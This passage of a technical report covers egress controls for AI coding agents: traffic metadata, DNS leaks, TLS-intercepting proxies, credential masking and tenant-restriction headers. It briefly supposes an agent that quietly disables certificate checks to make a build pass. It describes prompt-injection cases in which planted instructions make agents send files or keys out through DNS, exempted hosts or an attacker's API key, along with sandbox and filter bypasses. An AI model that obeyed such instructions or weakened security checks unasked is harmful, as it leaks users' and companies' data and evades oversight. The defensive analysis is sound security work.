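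The researchers also estimated what would happen if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall, so an observer could find some of these conversations with almost no false alarms.

That projection goes well beyond the data. At 5% recall, if the classifier wrongly flagged one in 200,000 ordinary conversations, half of its flags would be wrong. A set of 11,716 unrelated questions is too small to measure a rate that low. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading, because real traffic may differ from their test traffic.

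The researchers collected their results before OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft deployed defences, which all four had done by November 2025. In one test, padding each message with text of random length lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. They think this drop probably makes current attacks impractical.

Other work has extracted different information from the same kind of traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* summarises a study by Weiss and colleagues that reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses from token lengths and inferred the topic of 53%. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) introduced AgentPrint, which identifies the agent behind a connection. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives AgentPrint's F1 score, another combination of precision and recall, as 0.866. But *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) draws on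 earlier work on recognising websites to warn that laboratory performance may not transfer directly to realistic settings.

A company that monitors for leaks has a harder task than the one in the Whisper Leak study. Whisper Leak tested for a topic chosen in advance, used up to 10,000 labelled examples for each model and analysed metadata from the service's answers. The company doesn't know what a leak will look like, has few or no examples, and cares mainly about what the agent uploads. The study also shows that metadata can be sensitive, so a company should restrict access to its traffic logs.

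### Whose account receives the data

A classifier that sees only connection metadata cannot distinguish a leak from a permitted upload if both produce the same metadata. Suppose the agent uploads `customers.csv` to `api.example.com` twice, once with the company's API key and once with an attacker's. Keys from one service usually have the same length, so the two encrypted requests are practically the same size. They also go to the same address and receive similar replies. More training data would not help the classifier tell them apart.

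The leaks through Anthropic's Files API were of this kind.

As an exception, the account is visible without decryption when a service puts the customer's name in the hostname, as Amazon's storage service can.

### Leaks through DNS

Metadata monitoring can catch leaks through DNS that an HTTPS proxy misses. The proxy may decrypt and read every web request, but DNS lookups can bypass it. When a program looks up a name, the resolver may forward the query to the server responsible for that domain. If an attacker runs that server, they can receive data encoded in the name, even if the program never opens a connection afterward.

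Amazon Web Services (AWS) originally advertised the Sandbox network mode of its Bedrock AgentCore code interpreter for agents as "complete isolation with no external access". In March 2026, the security company BeyondTrust published its finding that DNS queries could still get out. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes how BeyondTrust's researchers controlled the interpreter remotely and extracted test files of customer records, API keys and financial data from Amazon storage. The extraction depended on the interpreter having permission to read those files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that the environment showed network access as disabled throughout.

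BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead, explaining that the interpreter needs DNS to reach Amazon storage. After the publication, AWS closed the route by mid-April 2026. In its documentation, AWS describes the mode as giving "limited external network access", which is more accurate than the original claim.

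Claude Code had a similar flaw in 2025, CVE-2025-55284. According to *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, the list of commands that Claude Code could run without the user's approval was too broad. An attacker who got text into Claude's context could use these commands to have it read a file and send the contents out. The entry rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger's account, adds that API keys and other data could leave through DNS requests. He reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic had fixed it by 6 June.

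In cases like these, the evidence would be in the DNS resolver's log. Typical signs are many lookups under one unfamiliar domain, with long names that no one has requested before. A domain name can have at most 255 bytes, so sending the 2 MB `customers.csv` this way would take at least almost 8,000 lookups. A 3,000-byte key could take as few as 12, which a volume threshold could miss. But the log contains the names themselves, so an analyst can examine them, unlike 10 extra bytes in an encrypted request.

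DNS over HTTPS (DoH) weakens this advantage because it encrypts lookups and sends them to a resolver as web traffic. Elaoumari (2025), in *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration*, a master's dissertation at the University of Kent, built a system to test the detection of data leaks through DoH. He trained three machine learning classifiers on a public dataset of DoH traffic, then tested them, along with a simpler fixed-threshold method, on transfers that varied in speed, size and timing. He argues that laboratory tests often use balanced datasets, whereas malicious traffic is a tiny fraction of real traffic. He aims to help defenders either detect a leak or slow it until it isn't worth the attacker's effort.

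Blocking these lookups is better than relying on detecting them. NVIDIA's advice to limit agents to designated resolvers ensures that there is a log, but those resolvers also need to refuse unapproved domains. Anthropic's current Claude Code sandbox is stronger because its proxy looks up a hostname only after it passes the allowlist, and sandboxed commands can't send UDP, the protocol ordinary DNS lookups normally use. The company should also keep public DoH resolvers off the allowlist.

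### When the hostname is false

A destination log relies on the hostname supplied by the client, which may be running an attacker's code. In domain fronting, the client puts an approved hostname in the handshake and a different one in the encrypted request. This works at large hosting providers that serve many websites from the same machines, if the provider accepts the mismatch. The provider then delivers the request to the website named in the encrypted request, while the company's log records the approved one.

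Domain fronting works only if both websites use the same provider, and the provider can refuse requests whose names don't match. Docker warns that domain fronting may get past its filter. Docker's proxy terminates TLS by default, but some applications accept only a particular certificate and stop working when a proxy substitutes its own. Companies can exempt the hosts these applications use, but the proxy then can't detect domain fronting on those connections.

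A program can use a simpler trick against a transparent proxy that reads the name in the handshake but forwards the connection to whatever IP address the client chose. The program puts `api.example.com` in the handshake and connects to an attacker's server. TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate, so the proxy can't use it to check the name. Instead, the proxy can look up `api.example.com` itself and connect only to an address the lookup returns. An explicit proxy usually does this lookup anyway.

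Faults in the filter can have the same effect as a false name. SecurityWeek reports two in Claude Code's network sandbox. Because of the first, CVE-2025-66479, a setting meant to block all outbound traffic allowed all of it. Anthropic fixed this fault in November 2025. The researcher Aonan Guan found the second, an error in how the proxy handled hostnames, which let connections reach hosts the user hadn't approved. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* says the second fault lasted from 20 October 2025 to 31 March 2026.

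During those five months, an allowlist of approved names could not guarantee that traffic went only to those hosts. A log from the same faulty software may contain the same error, so a company should also record IP addresses at a separate point on the network.

### Encrypted Client Hello and shared addresses

IP addresses are less helpful when many websites share them. If ECH also hides the hostname, a monitor on the route may have to use one baseline for all the services the agent uses at that provider, rather than a separate one for `api.example.com`. If the agent regularly uploads 2 MB files to another of those services, the upload of `customers.csv` no longer stands out.

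The DNS log may help match each connection to a name, but this becomes guesswork if the agent looked up several names at the same provider. A client may also reuse an address from an earlier lookup instead of doing a new lookup.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) doesn't hide the hostname in a CONNECT request, so a company that wants a traffic baseline for each service has good reason to require all of the agent's outbound traffic to go through an explicit proxy.

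## How a proxy reads encrypted requests, and at what cost

An explicit proxy that only forwards bytes can log every connection to `api.example.com` by name, but it can't read the API key sent with the upload of `customers.csv`. The proxy has to terminate TLS to read the key.

### From the agent to the service, step by step

For the upload, the process has six steps:

1. The agent's connection reaches the proxy, which may be explicit or transparent. In Freestyle's *Inspect sandbox traffic with mitmproxy*, an example of the transparent kind, the sandbox's traffic goes to a separate machine, whose firewall rules pass TCP ports 80 and 443 to mitmproxy.
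2. The client begins a TLS handshake and expects a certificate for `api.example.com`. The proxy creates one for that name and signs it with the private key of a local certificate authority (CA), which exists only for this purpose.
3. The client checks the name, the dates and the signature. If someone has added the local CA to the client's list of trusted authorities, the check succeeds and the client completes the handshake with the proxy.
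4. The proxy decrypts the incoming bytes and parses them into a method, path, headers and body.
5. The proxy applies its rules. It can forward the request, change it, record it or refuse it.
6. To forward the request, the proxy opens a TLS connection to the real service, checks the service's certificate, encrypts the request again and sends it. The reply comes back through the same two connections.

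Some proxies contact the service before step 2, so that they can copy details from its certificate.

The proxy can stand in for the service without breaking the encryption, but only because the company controls the agent's environment and can tell the client to trust the local CA. A public CA would not issue the company a certificate for `api.example.com`, because the company doesn't control that domain. Trust in the local CA can be limited to a single program. Coder's *TLS Interception* describes httpjail, a tool that restricts one program's network access. It creates a CA on its first run, signs a certificate for each host, and passes the CA to the program through environment variables, without changing the computer's own list of trusted authorities.

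Parsing requests is difficult because HTTP/2 interleaves several requests on one connection, and a body may arrive compressed or divided into parts. If the proxy and the service interpret the same bytes differently, the proxy may approve one request while the service acts on another. To reduce this risk, the proxy can reject malformed requests and build a new request from what it parsed, instead of forwarding the original bytes.

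To block a request based on its content, the proxy must also hold back the request body while it inspects it. If the proxy forwards each piece of `customers.csv` as it arrives and detects customer records only in the last piece, nearly the whole file has already left.

The certificate check in step 6 matters more than the others because only the proxy receives the service's certificate. The agent receives the proxy's substitute, which looks valid whatever the proxy found, so the agent can't detect a forged certificate that the proxy has accepted.

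### Decrypting does not mean inspecting

A product may decrypt requests without recording their contents, or record them without blocking any. Current agent tools that decrypt requests usually do so to insert credentials, so that the agent never holds the real ones. The next section covers this technique. Blaxel, a sandbox provider, decrypts HTTPS traffic to add secrets to headers and body fields. This feature is in public preview, and Blaxel advises against using it in production. A buyer who wants leak detection therefore has to ask what a product does with requests after decrypting them.

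Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, and its experimental decryption setting is only for substituting credentials. A company that wants to inspect content can replace the built-in proxy with its own on the same machine, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check then stop applying to traffic sent to the replacement. The company can instead keep the built-in proxy, so that the domain allowlist still applies, and have it forward traffic to a corporate proxy elsewhere on the network that can decrypt it.

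The default decryption mentioned in the previous section applies to the sandboxes built into Docker Desktop. Docker has deprecated the commands for these sandboxes in favour of a standalone tool called `sbx`. The proxy in those older sandboxes decrypted HTTPS to enforce its rules and insert credentials, but Docker stated that its filtering did not inspect the content of the traffic.

Docker's *Isolation layers* says that in the current version, traffic passes through either a forward (explicit) proxy or a transparent proxy. Both enforce the destination rules, but only the forward proxy inserts credentials. The page doesn't specify which connections are decrypted, though the forward proxy presumably has to decrypt any HTTPS request it adds a credential to. The log described in Docker's *Monitoring policies* has much the same fields as the older one, plus the kind of proxy and sometimes a reason.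 It still has no column for the path, key or body, so it wouldn't help anyone work out what an agent had uploaded.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a stricter default. Network access is off in the usual local mode, in which the agent can edit files in its workspace. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if a user turns the network on but leaves the separate proxy feature off, commands have unrestricted direct access to the internet. If both are on, the proxy applies rules about destinations.

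The Codex proxy can also decrypt requests. viyatb-oai (2026), an OpenAI contributor, added this feature in February. It is off by default, and inspection of request bodies is optional. The change also fixed how the proxy's "limited" mode treats HTTPS. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that limited mode allows only the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for reading. The proxy can't read the method inside an encrypted tunnel, so in limited mode it now refuses the tunnel unless decryption is on. This is sensible, because otherwise any HTTPS upload could bypass the read-only rule. But a GET request can still carry data in its URL, as the prefilled Google Forms did.

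Cloudflare's Sandboxes intercept HTTPS by default, while its Containers do so only if the customer opts in and writes a handler, a small program that receives each request (*Handle outbound traffic*, Sandboxes and Containers editions). In both products, the customer's code determines what gets checked. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) gives an example handler that logs and refuses every request except GET. It would stop the POST request carrying `customers.csv`, but a handler that only forwards requests would decrypt the upload and let it through.

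Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall that reads the hostname from the TLS handshake and lets ordinary approved connections pass undecrypted. It terminates TLS only for domains where the customer has set it to insert a header or forward the request to another endpoint. For those domains, it can match requests by path, method, query or headers.

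| Tool | Decrypts HTTPS by default? | What it can do with a decrypted request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in proxy | No; an experimental setting turns it on | Replace placeholder credentials |
| Docker Desktop sandboxes (deprecated) | Yes, except for exempted hosts | Enforce destination rules, insert credentials |
| Docker's current sandboxes | Not specified in *Isolation layers* | Insert credentials, through the forward proxy only |
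| Codex network proxy | No | Enforce limits on methods; inspect bodies if configured |
| Cloudflare Containers | No | Whatever the customer's handler does |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Yes | Whatever the customer's handler does |
| Vercel's sandbox firewall | Only for configured domains | Match requests, insert credentials, forward elsewhere |

A company can also record an agent's actions without decrypting anything. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI audits its own use of Codex with logs from the agent, alongside network policies and centrally managed settings. These logs, like any record made at the tool layer, can miss what a script does while it runs.

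### What stops working

The most common failure is probably a rejected certificate. Many programs use the operating system's list of trusted CAs, but others include their own, and a program won't connect if the local CA is missing from the list it uses.

A user reported this problem in the Docker forum thread *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*. Web search worked in the sandbox, but a tool for searching Amazon's documentation failed because of a self-signed certificate in the certificate chain. The user asked how to make the tool's containers trust the proxy. A container has its own list of trusted CAs, so adding the proxy's certificate to the sandbox around it isn't enough.

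In Cloudflare Containers, the CA is created only when the container starts, so Cloudflare tells customers to copy it into the trust list at startup, before their application runs. Customers have to separately configure programs that keep their own trust lists. Cloudflare's Sandboxes product does most of this automatically. It looks for the usual CA files and sets variables for Node.js, curl, Git and Python's requests library. Cloudflare calls this a best effort, so unusual programs may still fail.

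Some fixes for failed certificate checks weaken security. Tools written in Go, such as GitHub's `gh`, can fail these checks in Claude Code's sandbox on macOS. Anthropic suggests running them outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access and no proxy, or loosening the network isolation if the company uses its own inspecting proxy. An agent trying to make a build succeed could well choose a worse fix on its own and skip certificate checks, which most HTTP tools have an option to do. The connection to a local proxy would then work, but if the agent saves the option in the code it is writing, that code may later run in production without checking the server's identity.

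A trust list does not help when an application uses certificate pinning, which means it accepts only one particular certificate or key. According to Docker, when a company exempted a pinned application's host in Docker Desktop, the proxy still enforced the domain and port but could no longer insert credentials.

Client certificate authentication fails for a different reason. Some services require the client to prove its identity by signing the handshake data with a private key. A proxy splits the connection into two handshakes, and a signature made for the first is not valid in the second, so the proxy would need the client's private key to sign the second. A company can give the proxy that key, which is reasonable if the agent has its own identity, or exempt the service from inspection.

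Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature calculated from their contents and a secret key. A proxy can read these requests and forward them unchanged, but altering them invalidates the signature. If Claude Code has given the agent placeholder keys, the original signature is wrong, and the proxy has to calculate a new one with the real keys. Anthropic lists three forms that the proxy can't re-sign, so they fail if the agent signed them with placeholders: streaming uploads, presigned URLs (links that contain their own authorisation) and requests that use a newer signature type called SigV4A. Streaming uploads are a common way to send large files, so a team that uses placeholder keys should test its storage tools early.

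QUIC, the protocol that carries HTTP/3, runs over UDP, so a proxy built for TCP doesn't receive its traffic. The usual remedy is to block QUIC, after which most clients fall back to ordinary HTTPS over TCP. Freestyle rejects UDP port 443 for this reason. Claude Code's sandbox allows no UDP. Docker's current sandboxes block UDP by default, but an experimental setting permits it, and Docker describes only destination rules for that traffic. Turning the setting on may therefore let traffic bypass content inspection.

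SSH has its own encryption and doesn't use TLS certificates, so a TLS proxy can relay or block it but can't read it. This is a serious gap for coding agents because developers often push code with git over SSH. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, git over SSH works once the user has allowed the host. On macOS it fails, and Anthropic recommends switching the repository's address to HTTPS, which also lets the proxy decrypt the push. Running git outside the sandbox is another workaround, but those git commands can then reach any host.

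Docker's *Local policy* requires a rule for the specific address and port before SSH can leave a Docker sandbox. But by default, Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent, a helper program that holds private keys and signs with them on request. Processes in the sandbox can't copy the keys, but they can use the helper to authenticate as the developer. A rule that permits SSH to a code host could therefore let an AI agent push under the developer's identity, leaving only metadata to inspect.

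Traffic on unusual ports can also go uninspected. Cloudflare's handlers receive only traffic on ports 80 and 443, and Cloudflare blocks traffic on other ports only if the customer has turned off general internet access, which is on by default.

### Interception can weaken the connection

Durumeric and colleagues made the best-known measurement of this cost in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017). A browser names itself in a request header and also has a characteristic TLS handshake. If the two don't match, other software has probably made the connection on the browser's behalf. The researchers applied this test to nearly eight billion handshakes at Mozilla's Firefox update servers, a group of shopping sites and Cloudflare's network.

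| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare | 10.9% (United States) | 54% |

The share of connections that became less secure depends partly on the browser. Firefox already made strong connections, so almost any proxy's replacement was weaker, while some old browsers became more secure behind a newer proxy. Among network appliances, the type of product closest to a company's egress proxy, 62% of connections became less secure, and 58% had severe vulnerabilities that could let an attacker intercept them later.

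These percentages don't apply directly to agents, because the data come from browsers and predate the 2018 release of TLS 1.3, which dropped many of the weak encryption methods behind the poor results. A new agent proxy built on a current TLS library probably does better. Its certificate checks are more likely to remain a problem, since they depend on how the developers configured the library.

A later study, *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018), tested 13 network appliances over more than a year and found serious faults in those checks. Four did not validate servers' certificates at all, and eleven accepted certificates signed with MD5, a method that researchers had broken years earlier. This was a laboratory test of selected products, so it can't show how common the faults were in use. A company can easily run a similar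 test on its own agent proxy by setting up servers with expired, self-signed and wrong-name certificates and confirming that the proxy refuses to connect to each.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) accepts that inspection can be useful but treats the proxy itself as a risk. In *Managing Risk from Transport Layer Security Inspection* (2019), it warns that decrypting traffic at a single device lets an attacker concentrate on that device instead of attacking each place where the data is stored. It advises organisations to decrypt traffic only once, because each further proxy adds another connection that may be weaker and another copy of the plaintext.

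Agent sandboxes make it easy to break that rule by accident. Claude Code and Docker can both forward their traffic to a corporate proxy, and if the sandbox's proxy and the corporate one both terminate TLS, the company decrypts each request twice. The corporate proxy may also miss some traffic because, according to Docker's *Architecture*, only HTTP and HTTPS can go to an upstream proxy. It seems best to have one proxy decrypt agent traffic and the other just forward it. The sandbox's proxy is usually the better one to decrypt it, since it can identify which agent sent the request.

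Interception also hides the TLS fingerprints described in the previous section from any monitor beyond the proxy. Such a monitor records the proxy's own fingerprint for every connection, so it can no longer use fingerprints to distinguish a tampered package that has its own networking code. The company therefore has to collect fingerprints on the agent's side of the proxy.

### A signing key and a store of plaintext

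Anyone who steals the local CA's private key can create certificates that the company's clients will accept for any website. To use them, the thief must also be able to intercept traffic between a client and the site. The damage depends on how many machines trust the CA and for how long. If every employee's laptop trusts it, the thief could impersonate a bank or a payroll service to the whole staff.

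A proxy that serves only agents can limit the damage from a stolen CA key. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes giving each sandbox its own short-lived CA and key. The key stays in a helper process beside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't read it. A stolen key would work only against that sandbox, and only while it was running. httpjail uses a simpler setup, with its CA's files in a configuration folder in the user's home directory, and only the restricted program trusts that CA. A company using httpjail should make sure the agent can't read that folder.

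The decrypted traffic may be an even more valuable target. Freestyle points out that a machine that decrypts HTTPS has access to credentials, cookies and request bodies. The proxy needs to hold these in memory only briefly, but a log may keep them for months. Suppose the company with 100,000 agent connections a day logs every request body, and each connection carries one request averaging 100 KB. The log grows by 10 GB a day, and after 90 days it holds 900 GB of source code, customer records and working API keys. A thief who could not get into the billing system might find most of its contents in the log.

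Keeping bodies for seven days instead of 90 would cut the store to 70 GB, but companies often discover leaks late. One of the faults in Claude Code's sandbox lasted for more than five months, and a seven-day log could not have shown what data had left during the first five.

A reasonable compromise is to delete request bodies after a week but keep a short entry for each request for a year, with the agent, host, method, path, size and the proxy's decision. The entry can also include a cryptographic hash of the body, a short code that is practically unique to those exact bytes. If someone later asks whether `customers.csv` left through the spreadsheet service, the company can compare the file's hash with the logged ones. They will match only if the agent sent the file unaltered and the proxy hashed it separately from the form around it, so the lack of a match proves little.

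Even a short log can contain secrets if it includes full URLs. The example handler in Cloudflare's post logs the full URL of each refused request, which is convenient for debugging. But some services accept a key in the query string, and an agent that leaks data through a URL puts the data there too. Removing the query string from the long-term record avoids keeping a second copy of the secret, but also removes some evidence.

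### Personal data and the monitoring of staff

Agents' traffic contains a lot of information about people. `customers.csv` holds customers' details, and a prompt may include an employee's instructions word for word, perhaps with a remark about a colleague or a medical appointment. An inspection system that records prompts can therefore end up monitoring employees, even if nobody intended it to.

European law limits such monitoring without forbidding it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an employee's messages, including private ones, on an account the employee had opened for work. The European Court of Human Rights decided that the Romanian courts had not properly protected his privacy. It said courts should consider whether the employee was told beforehand, how far the monitoring went, what reasons the employer had, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

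The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body of data protection authorities, addressed TLS inspection in *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017). It advised employers to configure the equipment not to log employees' activity permanently, and to consider leaving some traffic uninspected, such as private webmail, online banking and health sites. The opinion is guidance, not law, and the rules differ elsewhere, so a company with staff in several countries will need local advice.

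Using a separate proxy for agents addresses much of this concern. The employee's own browsing never passes through it, and a coding agent has no reason to visit a bank or a health site, so those hosts won't be on its allowlist. The proxy still inspects what employees type to an agent, so the company has to tell them this, restrict who can read the records, and avoid using the records to assess performance. If an agent runs in an employee's own browser, its traffic is no longer separate and would be hard to distinguish from the employee's.

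### How much delay to expect

If a company already sends its traffic through an explicit proxy, decryption may add less delay than people expect. Without decryption, the client's TLS handshake travels through the proxy to the service and back. With decryption, the client completes one handshake with the proxy, and the proxy completes another with the service. Together these cover the same distance as the single handshake, so the number of round trips on a new TLS 1.3 connection stays the same. The added time comes from computation, such as signing a certificate for a new host, and from any checks the proxy runs.

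Holding back the request body can add more delay. Over a link of 100 megabits per second, the 2 MB `customers.csv` takes 0.16 seconds to reach the proxy, and a 30 MB file takes 2.4 seconds. If the proxy waits for the whole file before forwarding any of it, the upload takes roughly that much longer. A proxy on the same machine as the agent avoids most of this delay because the file doesn't cross a slow link to reach it.

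Cloudflare runs its handlers on the same machine as the sandbox and calls the extra latency "extremely minimal", but gives no measurement. The claim is plausible for a handler that only adds a header, but it is weak evidence about the latency of one that searches every upload for customer records. A company should therefore time its own rules on its own traffic, measuring both the average and the slowest few percent of requests.

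AI services stream their replies piece by piece, so a proxy that waits for a complete reply before passing it on would make every reply seem to stall. A system that looks for outbound leaks can usually hold only the requests for inspection and let replies stream through.

### Decrypting only some destinations

Decrypting only configured domains, as Vercel does, reduces nearly all these drawbacks. Fewer secrets pass through the proxy in readable form, and pinned applications keep working if their hosts are exempt. Choosing which hosts to exempt is difficult because the company then sees only connection metadata for traffic to them.

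The four earlier questions about endpoints are a good starting point for deciding which requests to decrypt. For a git server that only the company's staff can use, all four answers are "no", so the company loses little by leaving those requests encrypted. GitHub and `api.example.com` each get at least one "yes", so the company should decrypt requests to them. Docker also notes that exempting a broad domain such as `github.com` from decryption leaves the proxy unable to see what the agent uses there.

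Companies tend to exempt hosts from inspection because a tool breaks or the traffic seems private, not because the exemption is safe. When a tool fails, someone exempts its host to get work moving, and the exemption stays after the tool has changed. An attacker who learns of it can use that host to avoid inspection, and if the host belongs to a large provider that tolerates domain fronting, the attacker may also be able to reach other sites through it. Each exemption should therefore have an owner, a reason and an expiry date, and where possible should apply to only one agent.

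The AI model's own API is the hardest case. Demonstrations by Rehberger and PromptArmor each sent files out through that host under an attacker's key. Yet a company might be tempted to exempt it from inspection because it accounts for much of an agent's traffic and carries the prompts and source code that make inspection intrusive.

The company can instead decrypt this traffic and record very little of it. A proxy can read the API key, path and method of a request to the model's API, refuse the request if the key isn't the company's, and log only the decision. The proxy still holds the prompt in memory briefly, so the machine needs strong protection, but no copy of the prompt remains for a thief or a manager to read.

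## Rules on accounts, methods and paths

A proxy that refuses a request because the API key isn't the company's is inspecting the payload, but it isn't judging whether the content is sensitive. It can also allow or refuse operations without judging the content, since the method and path usually show whether the agent is reading a file, uploading one or creating a public page. For the upload to `api.example.com`, the proxy needs only the API key, the method POST and the path `/v1/files`. It doesn't have to open `customers.csv`, so these rules work just as well if the sender has encrypted the file.

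### Refusing, replacing or overwriting a key

The simplest form of account binding is a list of approved keys for each host. The proxy reads the key in each request to `api.example.com` and refuses the request if the key isn't on the list. The list can hold hashes instead of the keys, so anyone who steals it gets no usable keys.

Such a list is easy to maintain for API keys that last for months. But many services issue access tokens that expire within an hour or so, and the proxy would have to add each new one to the list. Some tokens include a signed account identifier that the proxy can verify, while others are random strings that only the service can match to an account.

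With credential substitution, the agent never holds a real key. In Claude Code, where this is called masking, commands receive a placeholder that changes with each session, and the proxy replaces it with the real key in outgoing requests. If the agent prints its environment variables into a log, the log contains only the placeholder.

The user can list the hosts that may receive a secret's real value. Without this list, Anthropic says, the proxy inserts the real value in requests to every allowed domain. Planted instructions could then lead the agent to send the placeholder for its npm token to another allowed service, which would receive the real token. On Linux, if the user masks a secret inside a file but the pattern meant to find it matches nothing, commands can by default read the real file.

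Substitution protects the company's key, but it doesn't stop the agent from using someone else's. If the planted instructions include the attacker's key for `api.example.com` and the agent uses it, the proxy finds no placeholder to replace and forwards `customers.csv` to the attacker's account. When Claude Code's proxy can't re-sign a streaming upload to Amazon's storage, the upload fails with the company's masked keys but works with an attacker's unmasked keys.

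To close this gap, the proxy can refuse any request to that host that lacks the placeholder, or overwrite whatever key the agent sent. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, a post by Formal, which sells access controls, describes a mitmproxy add-on that sets the key header to the real Anthropic key on every request to `api.anthropic.com`. Formal presents the add-on as a way to hide the key from Claude Code, but it would also tie every request to the company's own account. If planted instructions made the agent upload data with an attacker's key, the data would end up in the company's account instead of the attacker's.

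Product documentation doesn't always make the difference between replacing and overwriting clear. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* describes a sandbox proxy that can either override a header or replace a placeholder inside one. Both settings keep the real key out of the sandbox, but only the override removes a foreign key. Vercel lists header overwriting as a feature of its credential injection.

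Overwriting one header is enough only if the service accepts credentials nowhere else. Anthropic accepts API keys and also OAuth tokens, which a program gets when a user signs in. Other services take keys in cookies or in the query string. If the proxy overwrites the API key but forwards an attacker's OAuth token beside it, the service may use the attacker's token. The safe order is to delete every credential the service recognises, then add the company's own.

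The rule also has to cover all of the agent's traffic. Formal points out that Claude Code has one proxy setting for its main process and another for sandboxed commands, and that neither affects the other. If a company configured only the first, scripts could still use any key.

### Having the service check the account

Only the service can look up who owns an unfamiliar key, and several large services offer this check. The company's proxy adds a header listing the organisations the company allows, and the service refuses requests from accounts outside that list. Vendors call this a tenant restriction, where a tenant is one customer's organisation on a shared service.

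Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a header that a proxy adds to Claude requests to list the permitted organisations. It covers the website, the desktop app, API keys and OAuth tokens, and requests from unlisted organisations get an HTTP 403 (forbidden) error. Enterprise plans and organisations that use Anthropic's developer console can use it. Developers can create new keys without anyone updating the proxy, because Anthropic checks which organisation a key belongs to. The proxy has to terminate TLS to add the header, because the requests are encrypted.

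An agent can send the same header itself, naming the attacker's organisation, so the proxy must overwrite any value it receives. *Tenant restrictions*, Anthropic's guide for its US government service, warns about proxies that only append their own header. Ordinary traffic still works with such a proxy, so nobody notices the mistake, but a client that supplies its own value may get past the restriction.

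The guide includes a good test for this. The administrator sets the proxy's list to an organisation the agency doesn't own, then sends a request that already carries a header naming the agency's real one. There are three likely results:

- 403 means that the proxy's value replaced the client's, as it should.
- 400 means that both headers reached the server, which rejected the request as malformed.
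- 200 means that the client's value won and the restriction doesn't work.

The commercial guide suggests testing only with the company's own key, which shows that legitimate traffic still gets through but doesn't show that the block works. A company should repeat the test with another organisation's key, and try a file upload as well as a prompt.

If the header is missing, Anthropic applies no restriction. Traffic that bypasses the proxy is therefore unprotected, as are requests to any host the company has exempted from decryption.

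Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2*, in the edition for its Chinese cloud, distinguishes a check at sign-in from a check each time someone uses a resource. A corporate proxy that adds the header provides only the sign-in check. An agent following planted instructions may never trigger that check, because the attacker can sign in elsewhere and put the resulting access token in the instructions.

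Microsoft does offer the later check, but not through an ordinary proxy. Settings on company-managed Windows devices apply it to SharePoint Online, Exchange Online and Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's office services. Microsoft's Global Secure Access service also blocks imported tokens on other systems, but only for Microsoft Graph. Microsoft doesn't support blocking a token copied from another machine and used with a third-party service such as Slack. These protections could easily miss a coding agent in a Linux container, so a company shouldn't assume that its existing tenant restrictions cover its agents.

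According to Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions*, the request header carries a list of approved organisation IDs. Google Cloud checks the organisation that the request is trying to access against this list. This blocks some uploads that a check on the sender's account would miss. For example, an attacker can give the company's account permission to write to the attacker's own storage bucket. The agent then uploads the file with the company's credentials, which would pass an account check, but Google refuses the request because the bucket belongs to an organisation that isn't on the list.

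A looser version in Google Cloud's *Examples of organization restrictions* also allows reads from Cloud Storage, which would be convenient for an agent that downloads public datasets. But the agent could then leak data by putting it in the name of an object it requests from an attacker's bucket. The attacker could read the name if the bucket's logs record such requests.

OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a header that restricts which ChatGPT workspaces people can use. The instructions apply the header to `chatgpt.com` and don't mention API keys, and OpenAI's API has a different hostname. The header therefore helps keep employees off personal accounts, but companies can't rely on it to stop an agent from uploading files through the API. ChatGPT also works without an account, so OpenAI advises companies to block the path that logged-out sessions use.

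| Service | Header the proxy adds | What the service checks | What can get past the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | `anthropic-allowed-org-ids` | The organisation behind the login, API key or token | Requests that don't pass through the proxy |
| ChatGPT | `ChatGPT-Allowed-Workspace-Id` | The workspace the user opens | Logged-out use; probably API requests |
| Google Cloud | `X-Goog-Allowed-Resources` | The organisation that owns the resource | Reads from other organisations' storage, if the company allows them |
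| Microsoft | `sec-Restrict-Tenant-Access-Policy` | The account at sign-in | An access token obtained elsewhere |

*Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a page of Microsoft's documentation for its network service, covers ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub, so a company may be able to manage several of these headers in one place. Smaller services seldom support anything similar. For the spreadsheet service at `api.example.com`, the company would probably have to rely on rules about keys.

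### Rules that the cloud provider enforces

A company that runs its agents in Amazon's cloud can have AWS check accounts, so the company doesn't have to decrypt any traffic. The company connects its private network to a service such as Amazon's storage through a virtual private cloud (VPC) endpoint, and attaches a policy that specifies which accounts may perform which operations on which resources. AWS has to decrypt each request to act on it, so it can see the account and the storage bucket when it applies the policy.

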